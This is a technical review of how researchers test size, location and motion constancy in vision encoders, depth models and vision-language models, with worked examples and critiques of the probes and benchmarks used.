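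Existing tests of encoders are less strict. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the features of 20 vision models to say which of two objects in a photograph is larger in three dimensions. They note that the task involves knowing whether one category is larger than another. A probe could therefore get most street scenes right by learning that cars are larger than pedestrians. Comparing only objects of the same kind, such as a large and a small box, would test constancy much better.

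### Models that estimate distance in metres

Metric depth models estimate the distance of every point in a photograph in metres. A tester can turn their output into a size:

true size = image size × distance / focal length

A more zoomed-in lens has a longer focal length. The result is only as accurate as the distance estimate, and the calculation is circular if that estimate was based on the object's usual size. *Camera Height Doesn't Change* (2023) describes a system that learns its scale partly from usual size, by estimating the dimensions of cars from their appearance. If a system relied on that cue alone, it would estimate that the replica 1 metre away was about 10 metres away, and the formula would then return the height of a real car.

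In a recent test, Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, cropped photographs and enlarged the crops to full size. This digital zoom makes everything look bigger without moving anything, so the estimated distances shouldn't change. For a zoom factor s, they describe the change with an exponent α:

new distance / old distance = s^(−α)

The right value of α is 0, and a value of 1 means the model responds as if the camera had moved closer. For the small version of Depth Anything V2, a widely used model, α was 0.95. In one street scene, its estimate for the same points fell from 28.5 metres to 7.8 at a zoom of 3, while a laser scanner measured 21.3. Blurring the pictures without enlarging them changed its estimates by only about 1%, so lost detail doesn't explain the drop.

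Three models that also estimate the focal length did better, with values of α from 0.31 to 0.36. When Noor and Arifin gave one of them, Depth Pro, the true focal length, α fell to −0.03, so its error came from its incorrect estimate of the focal length. However, using the true focal length made Depth Pro's overall scale slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs.

A size test could miss this failure. Suppose a zoom of 2 doubles a car's image width and the model halves its distance estimate. With the old focal length, the formula gives the same width as before, so the model seems to have perfect size constancy even though its distance estimate is wrong. With the true focal length, which has doubled, the formula gives half that width. Anyone who reports sizes from a depth model should therefore say which focal length they used.

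Some of these errors are understandable. Noor and Arifin show that a photograph at a zoom of 2 is identical to an ordinary photograph of the same scene squashed to half its depth. A car 4.5 metres long would be 2.25 metres long in the squashed scene, but its width and height would be normal. Only the proportions along the line of sight distinguish the two scenes, so a photograph of a flat wall facing the camera gives no way to tell them apart.

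Noor and Arifin conclude that Depth Anything V2 judges distance mainly from how large things look. That's likely, but zooming in also moves the bottom of a car farther below the horizon. On flat ground, a model that used only this vertical position would also halve its distance estimate at a zoom of 2. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, cite a 2019 study in which an earlier depth network relied mainly on vertical position, not apparent size. A tester could separate the two cues by enlarging a single car while keeping the bottom of its wheels in place.

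Height in the picture also misleads vision-language models. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked models which object was farther away and sorted the questions by whether the farther object was higher or lower in the picture. One version of Qwen2.5-VL got 60.9% right when the farther object was higher and 24.0% when it was lower. A model with this bias would tend to overcorrect the size of anything high in the picture.

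Jiang and colleagues tested 11 depth models on 4,406 photographs and counted a failure when a model got fewer than half of the measured points roughly right. Even the best model failed on 7.7% of the photographs. In 78.8% of all failures, the model got the shape of the scene right but its scale wrong. *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!* (2026) reports that depth models often make distant structures too small.

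Other objects in the picture seem to help models judge scale. Jiang and colleagues compared photographs of a table with and without objects on it, and 10 of the 11 models made smaller scale errors when the objects were there. The models may be using the familiar sizes of these objects, though the objects also add texture and shape. Current depth models can therefore estimate distances that give sensible sizes in many ordinary scenes. But these studies were not designed to test familiar things at unfamiliar sizes, so they can't show whether a model would measure the replica correctly or give it the size of a real car.

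### Size illusions

Illusions like the corridor shown to the pigeons can also test whether a network corrects for distance. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie across a pair of converging lines, and people see the upper bar as longer. The usual explanation is that the lines look like railway tracks, which makes the upper bar seem farther away.

In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024) provide pictures for testing networks on this and three other size illusions. To keep a network from learning the illusion during training, they scramble the parts of the figure and train a small decoder to estimate the size of one part from the network's features. They then test the decoder on the intact figure and check whether its errors match people's.

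They ran three of the four illusions on 15 networks:

- In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer with outward-pointing fins at its ends than with inward-pointing ones. Most networks showed no such effect.
- In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. The results were mixed.
- In the Jastrow illusion, the lower of two identical arcs looks longer. Most networks showed this effect, but some of the estimates were ten times the actual size, so the decoder may simply have been failing on these pictures.

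Biscione and colleagues report the layer with the largest effect for each network, which makes an effect easier to find. Their failure to find a Müller-Lyer effect is therefore more convincing than their evidence for a Jastrow effect.

The Ponzo illusion, which has the clearest connection to distance, was not one of the three. If a network did show it, the tester would still have to rule out a simpler cause, which is that the ends of the upper bar are closer to the converging lines. One way would be to put both bars well away from the kerbs in a photograph of a wide road.

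## Testing location

An object's position in an image can change because the object moved or because the camera did. Translation invariance is the ability to recognise an object wherever it appears in the image. People often confuse it with location constancy, the ability to keep track of where an object is in the world as the viewpoint changes.

Suppose a camera faces a kitchen worktop, with a mug 10 degrees to the right of the centre of the picture. The tester can turn the camera, slide the mug, or do both:

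| Change | Place in the image | Place on the worktop | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turns 10 degrees right | changes | same | mug |
| Mug slides to the centre of the picture | changes | changes | mug |
| Camera turns and mug slides, both 10 degrees right | same | changes | mug |

The classifier passes a test of translation invariance perfectly, but its output says nothing about where the mug is.

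A location is always relative to something, so a tester has to specify the frame of reference. In *Structure Constancy*, Green gives the example of a walking person's elbow, which moves relative to the viewer but stays roughly in place relative to the forearm. When a camera turns, a mug's direction from the camera changes, and controlling a robot arm attached to the camera would require tracking that change. Location constancy, however, concerns the mug's place in a frame fixed to the scene.

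Green also distinguishes weak constancy, which is attributing the same property under two conditions, from strong constancy, which also involves registering that the property is the same. A model that computed the mug's location separately from each photograph could have only the weak form.

### Why convolution doesn't guarantee invariance

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. If a mug in the image moves 5 pixels to the right, each filter's map of responses moves 5 pixels too, so the map is equivariant to the shift. Global pooling adds up the whole map, which gives a total that doesn't depend on where the mug is. Many people therefore assumed these networks were translation-invariant by design.

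In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six networks on 1,000 photographs and found that shifting the picture by one pixel could change the top prediction almost 30% of the time. They attribute this to stride, which means skipping positions to save computation. Suppose a detector outputs 1 at the pixel where a mug's handle is centred and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer keeps only the even-numbered pixels. The sum of the remaining outputs is 1 if the handle is on an even pixel and 0 if it is on an odd one.

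Blurring the map first solves the problem in this example. If the detector also gives 0.5 one pixel to either side of its peak, the even pixels add up to 1 whether the peak is on an even or an odd pixel. But large networks skip positions many times. In one tested network, the strides multiply to 60, so only one shift in 3,600 is sure to leave the total unchanged.

The failure rate also depends on the pictures. For one version of the network ResNet-50, it was 29% for shrunken photographs on a black background but 14% for shifted ordinary crops. Azulay and Weiss argue that training on shifted crops teaches a network invariance only for pictures like those it trained on.

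Image borders cause another problem. Many networks surround the picture with zeros (zero padding) so that filters can work at the edge. Filters there receive some zeros along with part of the picture, and later layers can spread the effect inwards. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) found a surprising amount of information about absolute position in common networks, and *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) identifies zero padding as a key source of it. According to *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), networks can use absolute location even far from the border.

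Networks can also learn to be more invariant to location. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained networks to classify small items at one spot on a black canvas, then tested them on the same items across the whole canvas. Among networks without pretraining, only DenseNet-121 did well on most sets of items. Every network did better when pretrained on ImageNet, perhaps because that training used random crops.

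Later training can weaken this learned invariance. Some networks had learned to name rendered objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, but after further training on the same objects at a single location, they averaged only about 80% across the canvas. An encoder's invariance is therefore worth retesting after fine-tuning.

### Small shifts in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, turns each into a list of numbers, and combines the lists in a step called attention. Attention by itself ignores the order of the patches, so designers usually add a positional encoding, which marks where each patch came from.

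*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) explains why vision transformers are sensitive to shifts. An absolute position encoding assigns a different vector to each place on the patch grid, so a patch's vector changes when the patch moves. A relative encoding uses only the offsets between patches, so it avoids this problem when the image shifts by whole patches. But a shift by a fraction of a patch, such as 5 pixels, still changes the contents of every patch.

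Training on huge collections of photographs makes a model's labels more stable under small shifts, though how much depends on how stability is scored. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the cropping window by one pixel, as if the camera had turned very slightly. DINOv2 kept the same label after 97.6% of random shifts. When they chose the worst shift for each photograph, it kept the same label for 93.5% of photographs.

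They also used DINOv2's features to find each photograph's closest match among 1,300 others of the same category. The worst one-pixel shift changed the match for about 38% of photographs. This test is strict because, with so many similar pictures, a tiny change in the features can change which one is closest. The result is evidence that the features change, but not that the change would matter for most uses.

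Results also depend on the kind of shift. Researchers often use cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other, but real cameras don't produce these. Shifman and Weiss tested a convolutional network designed to be unaffected by cyclic shifts, and the worst realistic one-pixel shift still changed the network's closest match for about a tenth of photographs.

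Michaeli and Soudry redesigned a transformer in a similar way. Its predictions stayed the same after about 99% of cyclic shifts, compared with 84% to 91% for the standard versions. It was also more robust to realistic shifts, though still not perfectly so. Training the larger version took 487 hours instead of 69, which may be longer than most users would accept for this improvement.

A model can give an object the same label when it moves and still encode a lot about position in its patch features. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict each patch's position in the image from its features. They used microscope images of uniform materials because in ordinary photographs a probe could infer a patch's height from the presence of sky. With DINOv2's features, the probes explained at least 80% of the variation in position. The values of some features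 increased steadily across the image, almost regardless of what it showed.

DINOv3 has this bias as well, even though its encoding is relative. One possible reason is that a patch at the left edge has neighbours only on its right, which gives its position away much as zero padding does. The bias was much weaker in CLIP and in classifiers trained on labels. A probe that reads such features is reading the place in the image, so its success is no evidence of location constancy. (Position can also be a false cue in tests of motion.)

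The patch grid can make a model look less precise than it is. In *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026) used DINO's features to match points in photographs with the same points in distorted copies. The median error was 4.33 pixels with the usual grid and 0.80 pixels when they applied the same weights to patches starting at every pixel.

### Scoring equivariance and invariance with SEIS

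SEIS, the method of Lin and colleagues, scores equivariance and invariance separately at each layer, without labels:

1. Run a batch of images through the network, then run copies that are slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled.
2. Put each set of features in a table with a row for each place on the grid and a column for each combination of image and feature.
3. Compress each table to its main spatial patterns, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variation.
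4. Find pairs of weighted mixes of these patterns, one mix from each table, that correlate as strongly as possible.

The two scores are averages over these pairs:

equivariance = average of ρ

invariance = average of ρ × |cos(w, v)|

Here ρ is the correlation between the two mixes, and w and v are their weights. The cosine between w and v is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. Suppose every feature moves one place to the right. The activity that was at place 3 is now at place 4, so the mixes are perfectly correlated, but their weights fall on different places. For this shift, equivariance would ideally be 1 and invariance 0.

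The formula as printed may not always give this result. The method computes spatial patterns separately for the originals and the copies, and w and v are weights on those patterns. If the whole feature map shifted cyclically, the patterns would shift with it, so the weights could match even though the features had moved. The invariance score did drop sharply when Lin and colleagues transformed some features directly as a check, so their program may handle this correctly. A cyclic shift would be a good first test for any new implementation.

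For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, mean equivariance across the layers was 0.56 and mean invariance was 0.05. Lin and colleagues then interfered with the positional encoding:

| Positional encoding | Mean equivariance | Mean invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Removed | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Replaced with noise | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The transformer's invariance score of 0.05 measures whether its patch features stay aligned on the grid. It leaves out the class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information from the whole image and that many transformers use for their final answer. The transformer could therefore still recognise things that move, and its labels could be very stable even if the patch features were not.

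The drop in equivariance is good evidence that this trained network relies on its positional encoding, but weaker evidence that transformers need one. Lin and colleagues changed the encoding only after training, so the network received inputs unlike any it had trained on. When Michaeli and Soudry trained a small transformer without a positional encoding, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 70.7%. But their network also contained convolutions, and they measured accuracy instead of equivariance.

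Part of the 0.56 may come from position alone. If some features follow the same pattern across the grid in every image, they will correlate between an image and its copy whatever the image shows. A tester could measure this effect by running SEIS on pairs of unrelated images and comparing the scores.

The scores are also specific to the changes tested, which mixed rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% and rescaling of up to 10%, so they don't isolate the effect of a shift. They also detect only linear relations between features. They are more useful for comparing networks under the same conditions. For example, training the classifier ResNet-18 on altered copies of its images raised equivariance in its deepest layer from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41, which shows that a network doesn't always have to give up one to gain the other.

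### Testing a place in the scene

A test of location constancy needs at least two views and a target whose place in the scene the tester knows. If the camera only turns, the correct answer is a sum:

direction in the scene = camera heading + direction in the image

When the camera's heading is 0 degrees, the mug in the kitchen appears 10 degrees to the right in the image. When the heading is 10 degrees, the mug appears at 0 degrees, so the heading and the image angle still add up to 10. If the camera moves sideways, the system also needs the mug's distance. When the camera moves half a metre to the right, a mug 2 metres ahead shifts about 14 degrees to the left in the image, but a mug 4 metres ahead shifts only about 7 degrees.

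The target should move in some trials and stay in place in others, or a model could pass by always giving the same location. The tester should also move the landmarks separately. Suppose a model has to locate a mug in a kitchen. If its answer shifts with the kettle when only the kettle moves, the model is locating the mug relative to the kettle rather than the room.

If the model receives the camera's heading instead of having to work it out from the pictures, a linear probe could do the addition even if the model doesn't, just as it could combine image size and distance in a size test. The model's own answer or an intervention on its features is then better evidence than the probe's result.

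### CanViT and its fixed canvas

Active-vision models take in a scene through a series of glimpses, so they need some way to combine what they receive from different places. Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CanViT*, do this with a memory they call the canvas. It is a grid in which each patch always stands for the same region of the scene, wherever the current glimpse is. For each patch of a glimpse, the model receives a position in the scene's coordinates:

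place in the scene = centre of the glimpse + scale × place in the glimpse

Coordinates run from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, and a scale of 0.5 means the glimpse is half as wide as the scene. If a lamp is at −0.5 in a glimpse centred on 0.5, its place in the scene is 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. In a glimpse centred on 0, the same lamp is at 0.5, and the formula gives 0.25 again.

Berreby and colleagues trained CanViT on about a billion random glimpses to reproduce DINOv3's features for whole pictures. They froze the model and used a linear probe to label the regions of new scenes. The overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over categories, was 39.6% after one low-resolution view of the whole scene and reached 45.9% with further glimpses. Repeating the same view helped at first but then made the results worse, so most of the lasting gain probably came from new views. The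 model must be storing much of the new detail in roughly the right places, or the labels would not have improved.

But CanViT receives the position and zoom of every glimpse instead of inferring them. The glimpses are also crops of still images, so near objects don't shift relative to far ones as they do when a camera moves through a room. These results show that the model can use a coordinate system its designers supplied, but a robot with an unreliable position sensor would need more than that.

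A cue-conflict test would show how much CanViT depends on the supplied coordinates. The tester could give it a view of the whole scene, then a closer glimpse of the lamp with coordinates wrong by 0.2. If the model relies only on the coordinates, the lamp's details should appear on the canvas 0.2 away from where they belong. If it also uses the content of the glimpse, it might match the lamp to the first view and make a smaller error. The tester would have to alter the coordinates of every patch, because removing only the separate viewpoint token made little difference in Berreby and colleagues' short training runs.

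Moving the lamp between glimpses would be another useful test. Berreby and colleagues warn that the canvas could become out of date when things move, and suggest adding a mechanism for forgetting. A canvas that still showed the lamp in its old place after a new glimpse of that spot would be stable, but it would no longer be tracking the lamp's location. (Keeping track of a lamp that has gone out of sight is a further ability.)

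## Testing motion

A video records how fast an object's image crosses the frame. To work out how fast the object itself is moving, a system has to correct for the object's distance and any camera movement.

### Correcting for distance and camera movement

For an object crossing in front of the camera, the correction for distance is a multiplication:

speed = distance × angular speed

The angular speed is in radians per second, and one radian is about 57 degrees. A car driving past at 3 metres per second moves through about 8.6 degrees per second at a distance of 20 metres, and 4.3 degrees per second at 40 metres.

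If the camera turns, the correction is a sum, counting movement to the right as positive:

angular speed in the scene = angular speed in the image + turning speed of the camera

Suppose the car 20 metres away drives right while the camera pans right at 10 degrees per second. In the image, the car drifts left at 1.4 degrees per second, so a system that ignores the pan gets even the direction wrong. If the camera moves sideways, the system also needs the car's distance to work out its motion, just as it needs distance to locate an object.

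### How people judge speed

Rock, Hill and Fineman (1968), in *Speed constancy as a function of size constancy*, had people judge speed without a visible frame of reference. With cues to distance, their judgments approached constancy. Without those cues, they judged by how fast the retinal image moved. This would be expected if people judge speed by using size constancy to work out how far an object has travelled and relating that distance to the time it took.

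But people may not always need to know an object's distance to judge its speed. A 3-metre-long car driving at 3 metres per second covers its own length every second, however far away it is. In *Mechanisms of velocity constancy*, Zohary and Sittig (1993) asked people to match the speeds of moving patterns at different distances. People matched the physical speeds as long as both scenes contained the same size references, and knowing the distances made no difference.

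Both accounts are probably partly right. Distler, Gegenfurtner and colleagues (2000) had three people compare the speeds of two cars at different distances in a virtual scene (*Velocity constancy in a virtual reality environment*). On a constancy index from 0% to 100%, people scored about 85% with the basic cues, which included the cars' size, and 25 points less without size. They reached 100% when the researchers added two more distance cues, the difference between the two eyes' images and the shifts produced by simulated walking.

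A network could use the same shortcut. If it measured a car's speed in car lengths per second, it would get the right answer for ordinary cars without estimating distance.

### Reading camera motion from an encoder

Most of the recent tests of networks are simpler and check whether the networks register motion at all. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called REVEAL. In one part, a model has to say whether the camera pans left or right, tilts up or down, or zooms in or out. The researchers made the clips by sliding or cropping pictures of still scenes. People were right 98% of the time, while eight vision-language models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. Guessing would score 16.7%. The best of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

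To find out where the information goes missing, the researchers trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with public weights. The probes had to distinguish four kinds of camera motion (both pans and both zooms), so guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained them on 1,280 clips and tested them on 320 clips of other scenes:

| Where the probe read the features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last block of the encoder | 39.3% |
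| Connecting network | 37.8% |
| Four layers of the language model | 32.8% to 37.4% |

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that camera motion is never linearly readable from the encoder, so no change to the later layers could recover it. The method can detect some information about time, since similar probes on the encoder classified clips as playing forwards or backwards with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

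Their conclusion about camera motion is still too strong. With 320 test clips, 39.3% is too far above 25% to be luck. The researchers also averaged the encoder's features over the whole image at each time step before giving them to the probe. In their pans, whatever leaves one side of the picture reappears on the other, so the picture contains nearly the same things throughout. The average may therefore hardly change, even if the features at each place show exactly what has moved.

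Feng, Musunuri and Su (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, used a more powerful probe on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, a small network that can gather information from any part of the image and then compare successive moments. They trained it on one-second rendered clips with 15 possible kinds of camera motion, several of which can occur together. The probe did best on features from the earliest of the four blocks they tested. REVEAL's probe read only the last block, so it may have missed a stronger signal in an earlier one.

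Feng and colleagues' probe of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder correctly identified every camera motion in 45% of clips. A small classifier reached 74% using features from VGGT, a model that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. They also trained a small network to imitate VGGT's features using only features from the early block of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder. Accuracy with the imitated features was 64%, so the encoder's features contained much more information about camera motion than the first probe detected.

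### How the probe shapes the conclusion

Sethuraman and colleagues found that no attention links different time steps in this encoder. Each time step combines two neighbouring frames, so its features describe little more than a still picture. Most of the evidence of camera motion lies in how the picture changes between steps, so a probe has to compare steps to detect it. A linear probe on averaged features can barely do this, while Feng and colleagues' probe has a layer for the purpose. When they replaced that layer with a simple average over time, accuracy fell.

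A probe can miss motion information in the encoder's output if it is too weak, or compute the motion itself if it is powerful enough. Testers should therefore report results from several probes of increasing power and also run the most powerful one on an untrained encoder.

### Camera motion or object motion?

REVEAL's main clips can't show whether a model distinguishes camera motion from object motion, because sliding a still picture to the left produces the same pixels whether the camera is panning right or the whole scene is moving left. Feng and colleagues' clips test this distinction better because things move within the scene and the labels come from the camera's true path. Most of the vision-language models they tested performed close to chance on these clips. The models often gave inconsistent directions when something in the scene moved conspicuously.

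*Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models often confuse object movement with camera movement, and left with right. Fine-tuning helped. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 10% on real videos and 11% on synthetic ones, but people still did much better.

Some of the confusion between left and right may come from an ambiguity in the question. When a camera pans left, the image moves right, so "which way does it move?" has two reasonable answers. *When Left Is Right?* (2026) argues that a model has to represent both motions and work out which one the question is about. Testers can mix up the two motions as well. The recipe that Sethuraman and colleagues print for "tilt up" would slide the view down the picture if rows are counted from the top, as they usually are, and the two tilt labels would then be swapped.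 People scored 100% on tilts, though, so the actual program probably labels them correctly.

### Speed, time and direction in four kinds of encoder

Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) compared encoders with different training objectives in *V-JEPA-LM*. They made a reversed, a half-speed and a mirrored copy of each of 1,200 short clips, then trained linear probes to tell the versions apart. Guessing would score 50%. The last column of the table gives results for a simpler way to detect speed. This method averages the features over each clip, finds the average difference between normal and half-speed clips, and classifies new clips by where they lie along that difference.

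| Encoder | Time direction | Speed | Motion direction | Speed, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (matches pictures with captions) | 65.3% | 73.5% | 97.4% | 50.3% |
| ViCLIP (matches videos with captions) | 56.9% | 70.3% | 97.5% | 71.2% |
| VideoMAE (predicts missing pixels) | 65.1% | 76.8% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| V-JEPA, smaller (predicts missing features) | 80.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% | 71.0% |
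| V-JEPA, larger | 79.7% | 84.7% | 98.6% | 78.8% |

V-JEPA clearly reads time direction best. Kim and colleagues say that it also reads speed best. This is true with linear probes, but VideoMAE gets a perfect speed score with the simpler method. A perfect score is a little suspicious. If clips were slowed by repeating frames, for example, an encoder trained on pixels might detect the repeats, so a tester should check for them.

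SigLIP encodes each frame separately, and reversing a clip only changes the order of its features. Its 65.3% on time direction must therefore come from the probe comparing frames.

"Speed" here means playback rate. A half-speed copy shows the same objects at the same distances, moving across the image at half the speed, so an encoder that responds only to image speed could produce these scores. The scores are evidence that the encoders register image speed, but they are not evidence about speed constancy.

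Kim and colleagues also tested whether a language model uses the information in V-JEPA's features. They showed two copies of the same clip, one above the other, and asked which played faster or whether their speeds were the same. A probe on V-JEPA's features was right 86.7% of the time. A language model trained on these features with ordinary captions and questions scored 33.7%, where chance was 33.3%. After they added training questions that depended on how they had altered a clip, such as by reversing it or changing its speed, the model scored 92.8%.

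An intervention suggests that the retrained model uses this speed information. On another set of speed questions, removing eight speed-related directions from the visual features lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 65.7%. Removing random directions that accounted for as much of the variation in the features lowered it only to 97.2%.

### How starting position can give away direction

All the encoders scored above 95% on motion direction, but Kim and colleagues warn that a probe could solve this task from the object's position at the first time step. Suppose a ball rolls from 20% to 80% of the way across the picture, and in the mirrored clip it rolls from 80% to 20%. A probe can learn that balls starting on the left move right, and it would then score 100% even if the encoder had received only the first frame.

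Starting every ball in the middle removes the clue in the first frame, but a ball that moves right then ends on the right, so its direction can be read from the last frame alone. In an ordinary picture with edges, no choice of paths removes both clues completely. If the balls that move left and the balls that move right have the same average starting position, the balls that move right must end farther to the right on average.

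A tester can weaken the clues from a ball's starting and ending positions by using short paths spread evenly over the picture. If each ball moves a tenth of the picture's width, the best rule based on starting position alone predicts the direction correctly only about 56% of the time. The tester should also train the same probe on the first frame alone and on the last frame alone. If the probe does much better on the whole clip than on either frame, a single position can't explain its success.

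This control can miss a clue if it repeats the wrong frame. Kim and colleagues repeated the middle frame of each clip to check six new sets of questions, and their models' accuracy fell from about 95% to 38%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The middle frame alone therefore wasn't enough. But a ball that started on the left may have reached the centre by the middle frame, so repeating that frame could hide the clue from the ball's starting position.

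Distler and colleagues took similar precautions with people. They varied the cars' starting positions and the delay before each car moved, and kept the wheels from turning so that nobody could compare the number of turns.

### Directional motion blindness

*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on simple videos, such as a yellow circle moving left, right, up or down on a plain background. The models chose from four answers listed in random order. LLaVA-Video-7B was right 27.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, though models like it are usually good at naming the object's colour. The researchers call this failure directional motion blindness. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better, scoring 69.5% on the same videos.

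The researchers then trained linear probes to read the direction at each stage of LLaVA-Video-7B:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encoder | 99.8% |
| Connecting network | 96.5% |
| Visual features inside the language model | 98.1% on average |
| Position where the model forms its answer | 95.3% on average |
| The model's own answer | 27.6% |

Starting position can't explain these scores. Lee and colleagues chose the start and end positions at random and tested the probes on new paths. If both ends of a horizontal path are random, an object that starts in the left half of the frame will move right 75% of the time, so a probe that used only starting position would score about 75%, well below 95%.

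Some of these probes, like REVEAL's, used features averaged over the image, so averaging doesn't always hide motion. A single object moving on a plain background probably changes the average in a predictable way, because the features retain some information about position. When a whole scene slides past and wraps around, the average changes much less.

The direction could therefore be read even from the layers where the model forms its answer, but the model didn't connect it to the right option. Lee and colleagues also applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers to see which answer each would give, and the accuracy of those answers stayed near chance. After they fine-tuned the model on 100,000 synthetic videos, that accuracy rose in the late layers, and the model's final accuracy reached 99.7%.

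This repair carried over only partly to other videos. Accuracy was 61.0% on videos of cut-out photographs of objects moving over real backgrounds. Lee and colleagues found that each direction of motion still changed the features in the same way as before, but more weakly. Strengthening this signal raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points. This is limited evidence that the weaker signal caused the errors, because they strengthened the signal for the correct direction in each video, which might have raised accuracy whatever the cause.

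They then added a second training task, called DeltaDirect, in which a small linear layer has to predict the object's direction of motion from the change in the features between successive frames. The researchers remove this layer after training. The table shows average accuracy:

| Training | Synthetic videos | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.9% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic videos | 79.3% | 58.6% |
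| Fine-tuned with DeltaDirect | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 39.7% |

The improvement on real videos is encouraging, since the fine-tuning didn't use any real videos. But DeltaDirect trains the model on an object's direction within the image, which could be the opposite of its direction in the scene if the camera panned faster than the object moved.

### Has any network made these corrections?

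None of these studies shows that a network corrects for distance or for camera movement. Feng and colleagues come closest on camera movement, because a system that estimates how the camera turns has one of the two numbers it needs to work out how an object moves through the scene. But they didn't test whether a system could use the estimate for this.

The closest result on distance comes from *SpeedNet* (2020), which describes a network that classifies whether a video is playing at normal speed or faster. In one clip, a person's image moves more when they walk close to the camera, but the network classifies the playback as normal throughout. This invariance is useful, but it doesn't show that the network estimates the person's actual speed, since a stroll and a sprint should both count as normal. The rhythm of someone's steps is also the same at any distance, so the network may recognise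 natural walking without estimating how far away the person is.

*QuantiPhy* (2025) asks vision-language models to estimate an object's size, velocity or acceleration as a number, given one of these quantities. This is closer to a test of real speed, but a model can answer some questions without using the object's distance from the camera. For example, if the question gives a car's length as 4.5 metres and the car is 90 pixels long in the video, each pixel covers 5 centimetres, so if the car moves 60 pixels per second, it is travelling at 3 metres per second.

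A proper test of speed constancy would vary distance, speed and size separately. Suppose the baseline is a car driving at 3 metres per second, 20 metres away:

| Clip | Image speed | Car lengths per second | True speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same car at 3 m/s, 40 m away | half | same | same |
| Same car at 6 m/s, 40 m away | same | double | double |
| Double-size car at 6 m/s, 40 m away | same | same | double |

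Only the last clip distinguishes a representation of true speed from one of car lengths per second. Like the replica in the size test, it needs a scene with visible cues to distance.

To test whether a system corrects for camera movement, the tester could pan the camera to follow a car driving right, so that the car stays in the centre of the picture while the street slides left. A system that corrects for the pan should report that the car is moving right. But so would one that only compares the car's motion with that of whatever is behind it, as some fibres in the frog's eye seem to do. The tester could detect this shortcut by filming the car parked in front of a moving train, with some of the street still visible. A system that judges motion relative to the street should report that the car is standing still.

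## Testing models that answer in words

When a vision-language model answers a question about a picture, at least four things affect the answer: what the encoder keeps, what gets through the connecting network to the language model, the wording of the question, and what the language model has learned from text. Each can cause a pass or a failure by itself. Suppose a tester shows a grey bridge by day and then under orange floodlights at night, and asks whether the bridge's actual colour has changed. The correct answer is "no", but a model could get it right or wrong for many reasons:

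| Source of the answer | Possible cause of a misleading pass | Possible cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | It drops colour altogether | It drops the cues to the lighting |
| Connecting network | It loses the difference between the two pictures | It passes on surface colour in a form the language model can't use |
| Wording | "No" is the right answer to every question in the test | The model takes "colour" to mean the colour in the picture |
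| Knowledge from text | Bridges rarely change colour overnight | Captions often describe floodlights as turning a bridge orange |

*Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests that models can have trouble linking words to what their visual features capture. Models trained on what infants see had visual features that distinguished sizes well. But all the models did only modestly better than chance when they had to match a phrase containing a size word to one of four pictures.

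### ConstancyBench

Sun and colleagues tested 155 models on ConstancyBench, a benchmark of questions much like the one about the bridge, covering colour, size and shape constancy. Shape constancy lets people see a plate as round when its image is an ellipse. The models' scores are consistent with a total of 236 items (50 on colour, 30 on shape and 156 on size), but the paper's breakdown of items by source adds up to 253.

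The table gives the average accuracy and how it changed with the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. It also gives the scores of o1, the best model overall, and Janus-Pro-7B, a much smaller one:

| Property | Average accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters | Variation explained by parameters | o1 | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.723 | 0.102 | 11% | 0.967 | 0.850 |
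| Colour | 0.588 | 0.099 | 10% | 0.820 | 0.975 |
| Size | 0.584 | 0.130 | 31% | 0.929 | 0.604 |

Larger models clearly tend to do better, but the averages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give a chance level. Three of the colour items shown in the paper are yes/no questions about whether a bridge or building has changed colour, and the answer to all three is "no". If most colour items are like this, a model that always answered "no" would score close to 1, and one that always answered "yes" close to 0.

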